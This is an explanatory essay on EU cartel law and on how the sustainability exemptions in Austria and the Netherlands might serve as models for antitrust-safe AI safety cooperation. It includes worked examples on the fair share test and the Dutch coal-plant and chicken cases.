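# Sustainability exemptions from cartel law in Austria, the Netherlands and Greece as models for AI safety cooperation

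## Cartel law, its exemption, and what AI developers are asking for

Cartel law is the branch of competition law that forbids rival companies from agreeing not to compete. Its central rule in the European Union is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The article's first paragraph bans agreements that restrict competition, and its third exempts those that meet four conditions.

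The ban covers some agreements that many people would like companies to make. For example, manufacturers who agree to drop a polluting product also reduce their customers' choice. Since 2021 three member states have eased the rule for such agreements. Austria changed its cartel statute, the Dutch competition authority published a rule on which sustainability agreements it will not pursue, and Greece set up a procedure that lets its authority supervise a proposal and promise in writing not to act against it. Developers of advanced AI now want similar leeway for AI safety agreements, meaning agreements between rivals to reduce the risk of serious harm from their systems. How far the European models could help them depends on what Article 101 forbids and on the limits of its own exemption.

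### What the ban covers

In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021), a competition lawyer and a researcher on catastrophic risk, gave an early statement of the problem for AI. They examined whether fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies would breach Article 101. These ranged from exchanging information about incidents to a promise by one developer to stop competing with a rival that is close to building transformative AI and help it instead. They concluded that most of this cooperation, if carefully structured, should not raise serious concerns, but warned that legal uncertainty could deter companies even if no authority ever opened a case.

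A breach of Article 101(1) has four elements. There must be an agreement, a decision or a "concerted practice" between independent undertakings, the legal term for anyone who offers goods or services on a market. It must be capable of affecting trade between member states. Its object or effect must be to restrict competition, and the impact must be appreciable.

Cartel law defines "agreement" broadly, to include gentlemen's agreements and unsigned understandings. An agreement counts even if the parties never carry it out. A concerted practice requires even less, only that companies "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition", in the words of the EU's Court of Justice. Companies cannot avoid the law by working through a non-profit, and Hua and Belfield expected it to apply to an association such as the Partnership on AI, which brings together technology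 companies, campaign groups and academics. The law also covers companies with head offices in California if they have customers in the EU.

Most of the legal risk depends on whether an agreement restricts competition by object or by effect. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that an authority need not prove what it did to the market. Price fixing is the standard example. Hua and Belfield also list limits on output or sales, payments to a competitor to delay a launch, and exchanges of information that make a rival's behaviour easier to predict. For any other agreement, the authority has to show a restriction by effect by comparing the market with and without the agreement. If two developers share a testing laboratory, for instance, the outcome depends on how many rivals they have and what else they learn about each other there. This comparison is harder than usual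 in AI because the product may still be in research and its market may not exist yet.

Some of what AI developers have in mind, above all a joint pause in development, closely resembles items on the by-object list. A restriction by object can in theory still qualify for the exemption, but companies find that hard to argue in practice.

### Four conditions, and nobody to ask

Article 101(3) exempts an agreement from the ban if it meets all four conditions. Suppose three makers of delivery vans agree to stop selling their dirtiest diesel engines after a certain date.

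- The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. The replacement engine burns less fuel, and the makers have the test results.
- Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. A florist who pays more for the van gets the money back at the pump.
- Every restriction must be indispensable to the benefit. The makers may need a common date, since whoever moves first loses the cheap end of the market, but they do not need a common price.
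- The parties must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. The three still undercut each other, and other makers still sell vans.

According to Hua and Belfield, companies must give specific evidence of what the gain is, how the agreement causes it, how large and likely it is, and how and when it will arrive. They must also explain why they could not have achieved it alone.

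No authority routinely approves these agreements in advance. Companies could once notify an agreement to the European Commission and wait for an exemption, but Regulation 1/2003, in force since May 2004, abolished that procedure. Companies must now judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, which lawyers call self-assessment. If an authority or a claimant later challenges an agreement, the companies must prove that it meets the four conditions, using "convincing arguments and evidence".

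Some agreements have a simpler route to exemption. In its 2026 comments to the US antitrust agencies, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, favourably described an EU regulation that exempts joint research and development between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. This is useful for two smaller laboratories, but an agreement meant to stop a race between the leading developers has to include most of them, so it would almost certainly exceed the threshold.

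A company that judges wrongly faces three consequences. First, the agreement is void under Article 101(2), so no court will enforce it. That hardly matters for an ordinary cartel, but a safety agreement is meant to bind a developer when it has the most to gain from breaking it, and a void contract cannot do that. Second, the Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Third, customers can sue. Hua and Belfield point to *Merricks v Mastercard*, a British claim for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers, which followed a Commission decision that had imposed no fine. The case settled for £200 million, but in-house lawyers have to plan for the claim as well as the settlement.

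### Who has to benefit

The fair share condition causes the most trouble for agreements in the public interest. Hua and Belfield, following the Commission's 2004 guidelines, say that customers' gains from the agreement must outweigh the harm to them from higher prices or lower output. On this traditional reading, consumers are the direct and indirect buyers of the products the agreement covers, and as a group they must end up no worse off. Benefits that arise outside the market for those products, called out-of-market benefits, normally count only if the people who receive them are substantially the same as the buyers.

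In a hypothetical example, the agreement adds €500 to the price of each van, and the makers sell 100,000 vans a year. Buyers pay €50 million more but save €30 million in fuel, and the cleaner air is worth €200 million to residents of the cities where the vans operate. Society gains €180 million overall, but the agreement fails because the van buyers lose €20 million. Even if an authority credited the buyers with their share of the clean-air benefit, and they made up 1% of the residents, that would add only €2 million.

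Without this strictness, companies could agree to charge their customers more and defend the surcharge by pointing to a good cause of their own choosing, a power that voters usually reserve for governments. Oddly, though, an agreement can fail because it helps so many people, since the wider the benefit spreads, the smaller the buyers' share of it. Hua and Belfield noted in 2021 that concern for sustainability was putting pressure on the focus on consumers rather than society as a whole.

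Preventing an AI catastrophe would benefit everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot, while the burden of a slower or more cautious release falls on paying subscribers. But a subscriber's own share of the benefit may be large enough to outweigh that burden. For example, an agreement might cost a subscriber €20 in delayed improvements and lower that person's risk of dying in an AI disaster by one in 100,000. If the value of a statistical life is €5 million, the lower risk is worth €50 to the subscriber, and the agreement passes even if benefits to everyone else are ignored. If the reduction is only one in a million, it is worth €5, and the agreement fails. Nobody can establish which risk reduction is right to the standard the exemption demands. Clean air poses a different problem, because companies can measure the benefit but most of it goes to people other than the buyers.

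### What the developers want

In June 2023 Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, told a US government agency that regulators should "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination". This modest request asked the authorities to explain the law without changing it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists kinds of cooperation that such guidance might cover: testing models jointly, telling each other about accidents and near misses, exchanging safety methods, sharing computing power, setting common standards and, as the most far-reaching option, agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

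By the autumn of 2026 the requests had grown. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Senators had meanwhile tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). In October Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

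Part of what Amodei proposed does not need an exemption in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observed that the EU had made much of his proposal law in August 2025. Felstead makes a related point about the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. A duty that binds every rival raises the minimum standard for all of them without an agreement between companies for a competition authority to examine, so an exemption matters for measures that legislators have not required.

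### Does the fear of antitrust law hold safety work back?

The best evidence that it does comes from Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a US House of Representatives committee in June that sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow. His spoken answers, in the transcript Hendrix published as *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026), concerned adversarial distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's stronger model in breach of the rival's terms. Meserole said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify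 distillation, and that because of antitrust concerns its members had not discussed how to counter it at all.

This is first-hand testimony from Meserole, who runs the meetings, about a specific conversation that did not take place. But Meserole did not describe the legal advice behind the caution, and the Forum was running a channel for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities throughout. Distillation is also an awkward example, because stopping it protects the members' commercial lead as well as protecting the public from models without safeguards.

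Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) had reported, citing anonymous "people familiar with the matter", that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about distillation attempts. According to ICLE's summary of the report, the companies were still unsure what they could lawfully share under existing guidance and indicated that clearer rules would lead to more cooperation. These accounts describe an exchange that went ahead, but in a narrower form than the companies wanted.

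What lawyers tell AI developers is known mostly from hearsay. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (August 2026) reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often name in-house counsel's worries as a central reason for not working together more. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would be unlikely to let ordinary employees of rival laboratories cooperate to any significant degree. This prediction is an informed guess by outsiders. Some care is warranted with the article because its writers had developed their own legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of a bill that would protect such cooperation. They concede, however, that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

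One frequently cited example of antitrust fears limiting AI safety cooperation is weaker than it looks. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour, but only models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggested that this limit was "potentially" due to fear of regulators. ICLE repeated the suggestion in its comments to the US agencies to illustrate the harm that uncertainty does. Neither company gave that explanation in its account of the tests, and a developer has obvious commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model away from its closest rival.

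When US companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks, the antitrust agencies looked into it and stated publicly in 2014 that some firms were holding back because of what their advisers had told them about antitrust law. No agency has made such a finding about AI safety. The public record for AI consists of Meserole's testimony, the companies' own requests for clarity or a waiver, and a good deal of commentary that relies on the same few incidents. It is convincing evidence that fear of antitrust law exists and narrows some exchanges of information, but it does not show how much safety work has been lost.

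Others doubt that the law is the obstacle. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argued in September 2026 that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* sets out four existing routes. The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

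The sceptics' case weakened in one respect on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the exchange of public statements six days earlier was an illegal agreement to slow down and that it makes their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to any company slowing down by itself. The claim may well fail, but a lawyer who had advised against even discussing a joint slowdown would feel vindicated by it.

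Almost all of this evidence concerns US law, and some of the uncertainty is specific to the US. In December 2024 the US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. Article 101 is not known to have stopped any of the projects in the incidents above. The closest thing to a European response, a remark by the EU's top antitrust enforcer in September 2026, offers little encouragement to cooperate. Law360 reported it under the headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

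The American evidence is still somewhat relevant in Europe because the same companies sell in the EU and a US waiver would not bind the Commission. Hua and Belfield expected cooperation that raises concerns under one system to raise similar concerns under the other. Public safety arguments face obstacles under both. US courts weigh the harms of many agreements against their benefits to competition, and Just Security's article notes that public safety arguments do badly in that exercise. In the EU, the obstacle is the fair share condition.

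Austria, the Netherlands and Greece each relieve companies of part of this risk in a different way. Austria's statute uses a legal fiction to treat the fair share condition as met once companies show that their agreement brings a certain kind of benefit. The Dutch authority, the ACM, adopted a general rule that it will not act against agreements that fit a published description. The Greek authority, the HCC, can issue no-action letters case by case, covering the conduct that companies have described to it. The Austrian method changes the legal test itself, as far as EU law lets a member state do so. Under the Dutch and Greek methods, the authority only promises not to enforce the law, which does not by itself stop a customer from suing.

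## Austria: a statute that treats consumers as having benefited

In 2021 the Austrian parliament added one sentence to Section 2(1) of the Cartel Act, which follows the four conditions of Article 101(3). Under the new sentence, consumers are also treated as receiving a fair share if the gain from an agreement "contributes significantly to an environmentally sustainable or climate-neutral economy". This English wording comes from Austria's contribution to the OECD's *Environmental Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2021). The German word for "significantly", *wesentlich*, can also mean "substantially", and much of the difficulty in applying the provision comes from that word.

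### A sentence in a larger bill

The sentence was part of a bill that also had to implement an EU directive strengthening national competition authorities. The government used the bill to reform cartel law more widely. The pandemic kept the justice and economy ministries from setting up a working group, so in early summer 2020 they wrote to interest groups to ask for their views.

The government gave its reasons in the explanatory notes to the bill, the *Erläuterungen* (2021). Its programme for 2020 to 2024 had promised to align national policy with the European Green Deal, the Commission's plan for a climate-neutral economy. The government conceded that competition law could not be the main solution to the climate crisis, but said it should contribute. It also said that lawyers disagreed about how far Article 101 allowed for sustainability, and that companies were avoiding agreements for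 fear of breaking the law. AI developers now make much the same complaint. The government cited two papers written for the OECD in support, but named no Austrian project that the law had stopped.

In the public consultation, some respondents objected that the draft settled the fair share condition but left the previous condition unclear. That condition requires an agreement to improve production or distribution or promote progress. Lawyers disputed, for example, whether a factory that pollutes less water while making the same product has made an improvement in the legal sense. If it has not, an agreement to reduce the pollution would fail before fair share was considered. The government therefore expanded the sentence and explained in the notes that a substantial contribution to sustainability can itself be the required gain, so companies do not also have to show an economic gain.

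The amendment took effect on 10 September 2021. A year later the Austrian competition authority, the Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde (BWB), published guidelines on it, the *Leitlinien zur Anwendung von § 2 Abs 1 KartG auf Nachhaltigkeitskooperationen* (2022). The BWB called the exemption unique in the EU. Apart from some special exceptions, it was also Austria's first departure from the European conditions for an exemption since the Cartel Act of 2005 came into force.

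The government had suggested such guidelines, but thought they would make sense only after some practical experience. The BWB had no such experience when it released its draft in June 2022 and the final version that September. The government also promised to evaluate the exemption at a suitable time, in light of developments elsewhere in Europe.

### What the fiction replaces

The government justified the sentence by arguing that a sustainable economy benefits the general public, even if some of the benefit reaches only future generations. The buyers of the product belong to the public, it reasoned, so they benefit too.

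This is true, but it shows only that buyers get something. The traditional test asks whether they get enough to make up for what the agreement costs them. The Austrian statute's legal fiction treats them as having received enough even if they have not. An opponent therefore cannot defeat the exemption by proving that buyers lost money, and has to challenge the ecological gain itself or one of the remaining conditions.

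Those remaining conditions are the same as in Article 101(3). Companies can also still use the ordinary route and prove that consumers get a fair share of the benefits, for example because the agreement saves customers money. The BWB expects the new route to be useful mainly where an agreement raises production costs, at least in the short term.

Many agreements need neither route because they do not restrict competition. The BWB's examples include a shared list of sustainable suppliers that nobody has to buy from, a campaign to make consumers aware of their environmental footprint, and rules about plastic or heating in the companies' own offices. Voluntary standards that are open to all are usually allowed too. A separate exception covers competitors with a combined market share of up to 10%, provided they do not set out to fix prices, limit output or divide the market.

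### The BWB's test, step by step

An invented case shows how the test works. The commercial laundries along an Austrian river agree that each will fit filters by a certain date to keep detergent residues out of the water. They pass the cost of the filters on to their customers.

The guidelines set five conditions: an efficiency gain, an ecological contribution, a substantial contribution, indispensable restrictions and some remaining competition. In practice the BWB checks indispensability second to save work. An agreement that restricts competition more than necessary is unlawful whatever its benefits, so the BWB doesn't have to value them. It also doesn't have to value any gain that the companies could have achieved without the agreement, because such gains don't count.

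The companies must first show an efficiency gain, meaning a better use of scarce resources that leaves society as a whole better off. Merely moving money from customers to laundries does not count. The companies must describe the gain in objective, concrete and verifiable terms. For water pollution, the BWB wants to know exactly how the agreement reduces it, by roughly how much, and when. Benefits to later generations can count, for example where damage would be irreversible, but the companies should normally be able to say when those benefits will arrive.

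The gain must also come from what the government called an "innovative step", meaning an improvement in production or distribution, or technical or economic progress. The laundries' filters qualify, since the government's explanatory notes list waste-water filters as an example, along with joint distribution and cars that emit less carbon dioxide. An agreement among the laundries to raise prices until people washed less, or to divide the towns along the river between them, would fail this requirement even if the lower output made the river cleaner, because bare price and territory deals contain no such step. Similarly, the government said that bus companies may agree to switch to a greener fuel, but not on ticket prices. The requirement would be awkward for a joint pause in AI development, which also works by restricting activity.

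The BWB does not expect companies to be able to justify restrictions by object. If an agreement pursues both a sustainability goal and an anticompetitive one, however, the companies have to prove that the sustainability goal is genuine. If it is uncertain whether they will reach that goal, the BWB leaves it out of the assessment. Taken literally, this means that a 50% chance of a €12 million benefit counts as nothing, whereas an economist would value it at €6 million. The BWB may not intend to be this strict, since it accepts estimates with upper and lower bounds elsewhere in the guidelines. It says it is worried about greenwashing, where companies use a doubtful green benefit to disguise a cartel.

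The definition of environmental damage is also narrow. It includes creating the conditions for future pollution, but only if the danger is immediate and the damage is sufficiently likely to occur in the near future. Applied unchanged to AI, this standard would exclude most agreements meant to prevent an unlikely catastrophe.

The laundries must next show that their agreement is indispensable, meaning that no less restrictive arrangement would deliver the same gain. If they can show only that acting together is cheaper, the BWB instead applies the ordinary test, under which they must prove that their customers receive a fair share.

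The BWB also disregards improvements that competition would have brought about anyway. For the same reason, an agreement that merely meets a legal minimum normally fails. If Austrian law already required the filters, the laundries would have to install them with or without an agreement. But the BWB allows exceptions:

- The companies can show that they are unable to meet the legal requirement without cooperating.
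- The agreement overcomes a considerable disadvantage for whoever moves first, because rivals would otherwise free-ride.
- The agreement has positive spillover effects on companies outside it.

The laundries would probably rely on the first-mover argument even without a legal minimum. A laundry that installed filters when its competitors did not would have higher costs and could lose hotel customers to them. The government illustrated the argument with compact packaging, which it said would not catch on while conventional packages remained on the shelf. That example is less convincing than it looks, because a manufacturer can print on a smaller packet that it contains just as much.

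Even an indispensable agreement may last only as long as objectively necessary, and it may contain no unnecessary side terms. The laundries need a common deadline for the filters, but not a common surcharge to pay for them.

Only then does the BWB ask whether the gain is ecological. The guidelines list the benefits that count:

- climate protection, by avoiding, reducing or storing greenhouse gases
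- adaptation to climate change
- the move to a circular economy, for example through products that last longer or are easier to repair
- less pollution of air, water or soil
- prevention of environmental damage
- protection or restoration of biodiversity and ecosystems
- sustainable use and protection of water and marine resources

Ecological benefits not on the list can also count. A benefit can arise in the market where the agreement restricts competition or in another one, and even outside Austria.

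Under the no-significant-harm rule, an agreement fails if it significantly improves one ecological area but significantly harms another. If the laundries burned the sludge from their filters and seriously polluted the air, their agreement would fail despite a much cleaner river. The law is less strict about harm to customers, whose losses the companies may set against benefits to other people.

An agreement can also appear to help the environment without doing so. The EU caps total emissions from certain industries and lets companies trade permits within the cap. If companies covered by the scheme agree to emit less, they free up permits that others can use, and total emissions stay the same. The BWB calls this the waterbed effect and tells companies to take it into account.

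### Weighing the river against the laundry bills

The contribution must also be substantial. The BWB interprets this as a comparison of benefits and harm, although the statute's wording might suggest a minimum size for the ecological benefit. A contribution is substantial if the ecological benefits, counted from the point of view of the general public, at least offset the harm to competition in the affected market.

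Suppose the filters cost laundry customers €4 million a year, and this is the only harm to competition. The cleaner river is worth €6 million a year, spread evenly over the 1 million people who live near it. Only 50,000 of them are laundry customers.

| Group | People | Benefit per year | Cost per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry customers | 50,000 | €0.3 million | €4 million | −€3.7 million |
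| Other residents | 950,000 | €5.7 million | none | +€5.7 million |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | €6 million | €4 million | +€2 million |

Each customer pays €80 a year for a benefit worth €6. The agreement fails the traditional fair share test because customers' total benefit of €0.3 million does not make up for their €4 million cost. It would pass only if the filters cost customers no more than €0.3 million in total or if, at the same total cost, about two thirds of the residents were customers. The agreement passes the Austrian test, which compares the €6 million benefit to all residents with the €4 million cost.

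The BWB explains the idea behind this with the Kaldor-Hicks criterion. A change meets the criterion if the people who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Here the other residents could pay the customers €3.7 million, or about €3.90 each out of their €6 gain, and keep €2 million between them. But nobody has to pay this compensation, and the customers remain €3.7 million out of pocket.

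A court might not accept the BWB's reading. Under the government's explanatory notes, the benefits must clearly outweigh the disadvantages, while the BWB requires only that they offset them. The laundries might meet either standard, but if the river benefits were worth only €4.1 million, the laundries would pass the BWB's test and could easily fail the government's. The government also wrote that the contribution must reach a certain intensity, which sounds more like a minimum size. Even the BWB says in its introduction that agreements with only slight ecological benefits will not usually qualify, although under its own formula a slight benefit would justify an even slighter restriction.

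The BWB accepts an argument without figures where the benefit is obviously large and the restriction obviously small. Where the balance is unclear, it expects companies to estimate both in money. If only one of the two is in doubt, they may need to estimate only that one.

The laundries could estimate the value of a cleaner river from existing studies of what people are willing to pay for cleaner water, provided that incomes, population density and pollution levels are comparable. Sometimes a rough calculation is enough, and sometimes the companies may have to commission a survey. They may not substitute their own opinion of what the public wants. They should disclose their methods and assumptions and give a range as well as a central estimate. This is easier for a pollutant with published cost estimates than for a benefit that nobody has measured.

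The last step concerns the competition that remains, and the BWB is fairly relaxed about it. An agreement may cover a whole industry if the companies still compete strongly on at least one important point, such as price, or if enough outside competitors remain. For example, the laundries can all fit filters and still compete on price. Companies may even eliminate competition for a limited time, as long as this does not affect how it develops in the longer term. But some competition has to survive, however large the ecological benefit.

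### Where the exemption stops

The sentence covers only ecological benefits. If an agreement serves purely social goals, such as better working conditions, the parties have to meet the ordinary test and prove that their buyers receive a fair share of the benefits.

It also helps only if the agreement has no effect on trade between member states. Where there is such an effect, Article 101 applies, and Austrian law may not lead to a different result. The BWB warns that this can be the case where an agreement:

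- covers all of Austria or a substantial part of it
- concerns markets in more than one member state
- deals directly with cross-border business
- includes companies from more than one member state

The exemption would not cover an agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the safety of their models, because such an agreement would be neither ecological nor local.

Few agreements both need the sustainability exemption and qualify for it. The exception for minor cartels already covers companies that together hold no more than 10% of the market and avoid the worst restrictions. An agreement that extends over much of the country probably does not qualify. The exemption is therefore most useful to companies with a sizeable share of a local market, like the laundries, when their ecological plan would leave their own customers worse off overall.

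Even those companies get limited legal certainty. The guidelines describe how the BWB intends to apply the law, but they do not bind the courts or the Federal Cartel Prosecutor, another public body that can bring cases. With few exceptions, the BWB does not decide cases itself. It investigates and applies to the Cartel Court, which can fine companies and order them to stop the conduct.

Companies that remain unsure can ask the BWB for informal guidance on a planned agreement. The BWB usually consults the Cartel Prosecutor before answering, which reduces the risk that one office approves what the other challenges. Its answer applies only to the facts the companies presented and again does not bind the courts. Companies that ask about an agreement already in operation must suspend it during the review or agree on other suitable measures with the BWB.

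The BWB may also have less freedom than some other authorities to promise not to act against companies. In the explanatory notes, the government said that an authority may set priorities among vague suspicions, but may not ignore a well-founded suspicion that companies have breached Article 101. On that view, Austria could not easily protect an agreement by publishing a promise not to enforce the law against it, so changing the statute was the more natural choice, although the government did not give this as a reason for doing so.

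### No known case in five years

In November 2021, two months after the sentence took effect, Austria told the OECD that it had no practical experience to report. The following year, the BWB consulted on the guidelines and explicitly asked for examples. It heard from the chambers of commerce, labour and agriculture, the bar, the consumer-goods company Henkel and several economics professors, among others. The BWB reported that it still had difficulty finding cases that illustrated the provision, and said it would add some as they arose in practice.

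The climate ministry had helped the BWB prepare its draft guidelines, but the ministry's own flagship project, the Green Finance Alliance, could not use the exemption either. The alliance is a group of Austrian banks, insurers and pension funds, with eleven members in August 2024. Members commit to aligning their investments, loans and insurance business with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, and to withdrawing from coal, oil and gas. *Kartellrechtliche Beurteilung der "Green Finance Alliance"* (2024), by the law firm E+H Rechtsanwälte, concluded that the exemption did not apply because many Austrian financial companies also work abroad, especially in central and eastern Europe, and the business concerned crosses borders. The alliance therefore had to be judged under Article 101.

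E+H knew of no Austrian decision on the exemption by September 2024. As of 2026, there is still no known opinion or court ruling that applies it, and no known reform or evaluation of it. In 2025 the Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde (BWB) started 19 proceedings in the Cartel Court, and the courts imposed fines of €81.74 million at its request, according to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026). The report has sections on markets from beer to heart valves but none on the sustainability exemption. The BWB also commented on four draft laws that year, none of which was an amendment to the Cartel Act.

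Some companies may have used the exemption without leaving a public record, because companies assess their own agreements. A group of laundries, for example, could have read the guidelines, done the calculations and fitted filters without any public record. But if many companies had relied on the exemption, at least one example would probably have been published by now.

The narrow scope is the most likely explanation for the difficulty of finding examples, and the Green Finance Alliance supports it. Another possibility is that few projects needed an exemption. The BWB says that in its experience, and that of most European authorities, the law already allowed companies to cooperate on sustainability. If so, that would weaken the claim that cartel law holds green projects back. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

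Opinions on the provision differ. Its supporters value its clarity on a question where the Commission has been more cautious. E+H notes that the Commission's 2023 guidance is much stricter than the Austrian rule, since buyers in the affected market must still share in the benefit. In the laundry example, the Austrian rule allows an agreement that leaves the region €2 million better off each year, while the traditional rule forbids it.

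The BWB was among the critics of the draft bill. It argued that competition drives innovation, and that studies had regularly found little investment in sustainability when companies were allowed to form cartels for that purpose. A company that no longer has to fear a greener rival has less reason to become greener itself. The BWB also feared that companies would offer modest agreements to ward off stricter environmental laws, and it wanted to prioritise prosecuting cartels that harm the environment. It has applied the law as parliament wrote it, but it still expresses some doubt in its guidelines, where it calls free competition the best driver of change in most cases, especially when consumers are willing to buy sustainable products.

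## The Netherlands: a published rule on which agreements will not be pursued

The Dutch model leaves the cartel statute as it is. In October 2023 the competition authority, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), published a rule describing sustainability agreements that it will not pursue. The rule came out of ten years of debate, which began when the ACM turned down an agreement to close coal-fired power plants and another to sell only chickens raised in slightly better conditions.

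### Coal plants and chickens

In 2013 Dutch employers, trade unions, environmental groups and public authorities reached a national Energy Agreement. As part of it, electricity producers planned to close five coal plants built in the 1980s, which made up about 10% of Dutch generating capacity. The producers' association, Energie-Nederland, asked the ACM whether the plan would be lawful.

The ACM replied that September with an informal analysis, *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt met betrekking tot de voorgenomen afspraak* (2013). It relied partly on calculations by the research institute ECN, which assumed that two of the plants would close by 2017 and the other three by 2022 even without a deal. The deal would therefore reduce pollution only from 2016 to 2021. The ACM valued the benefits in an average year of that period as follows:

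| Pollutant | Emissions avoided per year | Value per kilogram | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1,500 tonnes | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2,000 tonnes | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 100 tonnes | €44.30 | €4.4 million |
| Carbon dioxide | 4.7 million tonnes | not counted | none |

The total is about €30 million. For nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, the ACM used the cost of other measures that the Netherlands would no longer need to stay below its national emission ceilings. Fine particles had no ceiling, so it used an estimate of the damage they do to health and life expectancy.

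The ACM left carbon dioxide out of its assessment because of the waterbed effect. The plants were covered by the EU's emissions trading scheme, so if they closed, their emissions would be "merely transferred elsewhere", according to its press statement *Deal over closing down coal power plants harms consumers* (2013).

The ACM weighed these benefits against its estimate that wholesale electricity prices would rise by 0.9%, costing users €75 million a year. Over six years, users would pay €450 million for benefits worth €180 million. The producers' side disputed several assumptions, including fuel prices and closing dates. The ACM answered that such uncertainties could work in either direction, and that the companies had the burden of proof. The organisations behind the Energy Agreement accepted the ACM's conditions and looked for alternatives, according to a paper from the Tweede Kamer, the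 lower house of parliament.

The ACM's figures cast doubt on the law firm De Brauw's (2020) later description of the coal deal as a perfect example of an agreement that might be exempt if the ACM counted benefits to society as a whole. The ACM's €30 million was already an estimate of the value to Dutch society, and nearly everyone in the country uses electricity. The deal failed mainly because the ACM counted no benefit from carbon dioxide reductions. If the closures had actually removed 4.7 million tonnes a year, a value of about €10 a tonne would have closed the gap between benefits and costs.

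The chicken case depended much more on what buyers themselves would pay. Supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors had agreed to replace all regular supermarket chicken with a "Chicken of Tomorrow" by 2020. The new chickens would grow more slowly and have more straw, and farmers would keep 19 per square metre instead of 21. The participating supermarkets sold about 95% of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought.

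The ACM asked more than 1,600 consumers to choose between hypothetical products that differed in price and in the chickens' living conditions, to find out what they thought the changes were worth. *Valuing Sustainability* (van der Veer, 2015) explains the method. If someone prefers a €10 chicken with more space to an €8 chicken with less, the extra space is worth at least €2 to that person.

The ACM (2015) used this research to value the animal welfare measures at 68 cents per kilogram of fillet and the environmental measures at 14 cents. It counted nothing for public health, because the sector would meet its target for reducing antibiotics anyway. The benefits came to 82 cents and the extra costs to €1.46, so consumers would be worse off and the agreement failed.

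Peter van Horne, the poultry economist who had calculated the €1.46, objected to how the ACM used it. The trade publication Pluimveeweb reported in *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen* that the figure was the supermarkets' extra cost, which they would not necessarily pass on in full. The ACM had also assigned the whole cost to fillet instead of spreading it over other products. On the ACM's figures, consumers would have broken even if supermarkets had passed on 56% of the cost. But companies that all face the same cost increase usually pass on most of it, so the ACM's assumption that supermarkets would pass on all of it was reasonable, if harsh.

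In the survey, consumers also said they would pay almost €12 more per kilogram for chicken with one star from an animal welfare label. This was more than such chicken cost, yet few people bought it. The ACM concluded that the label's advantages were not being explained well in the market. Alternatively, people may overstate in surveys what they would pay, in which case even the estimate of 82 cents was too high.

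The ACM also doubted that the agreement was necessary, because supermarkets already competed on animal welfare. Van der Veer found this unconvincing, because the better chicken was a niche product for people who cared less about price, and a supermarket that stopped selling the cheapest chicken could still lose many customers to its rivals. Later evidence supported the ACM, which found in *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* (2020) that virtually all the chicken on sale exceeded the proposed standard, without any agreement. The companies had meant to complete the switch that same year.

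### What the drafts offered

The two refusals worried the government, and the economics minister said in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2015) that they had raised many questions. In 2016 the ACM published basic principles for its oversight, which already described some sustainability arrangements it would take no action against. It made a more ambitious proposal in July 2020 in its draft guidelines, *Sustainability agreements* (2020).

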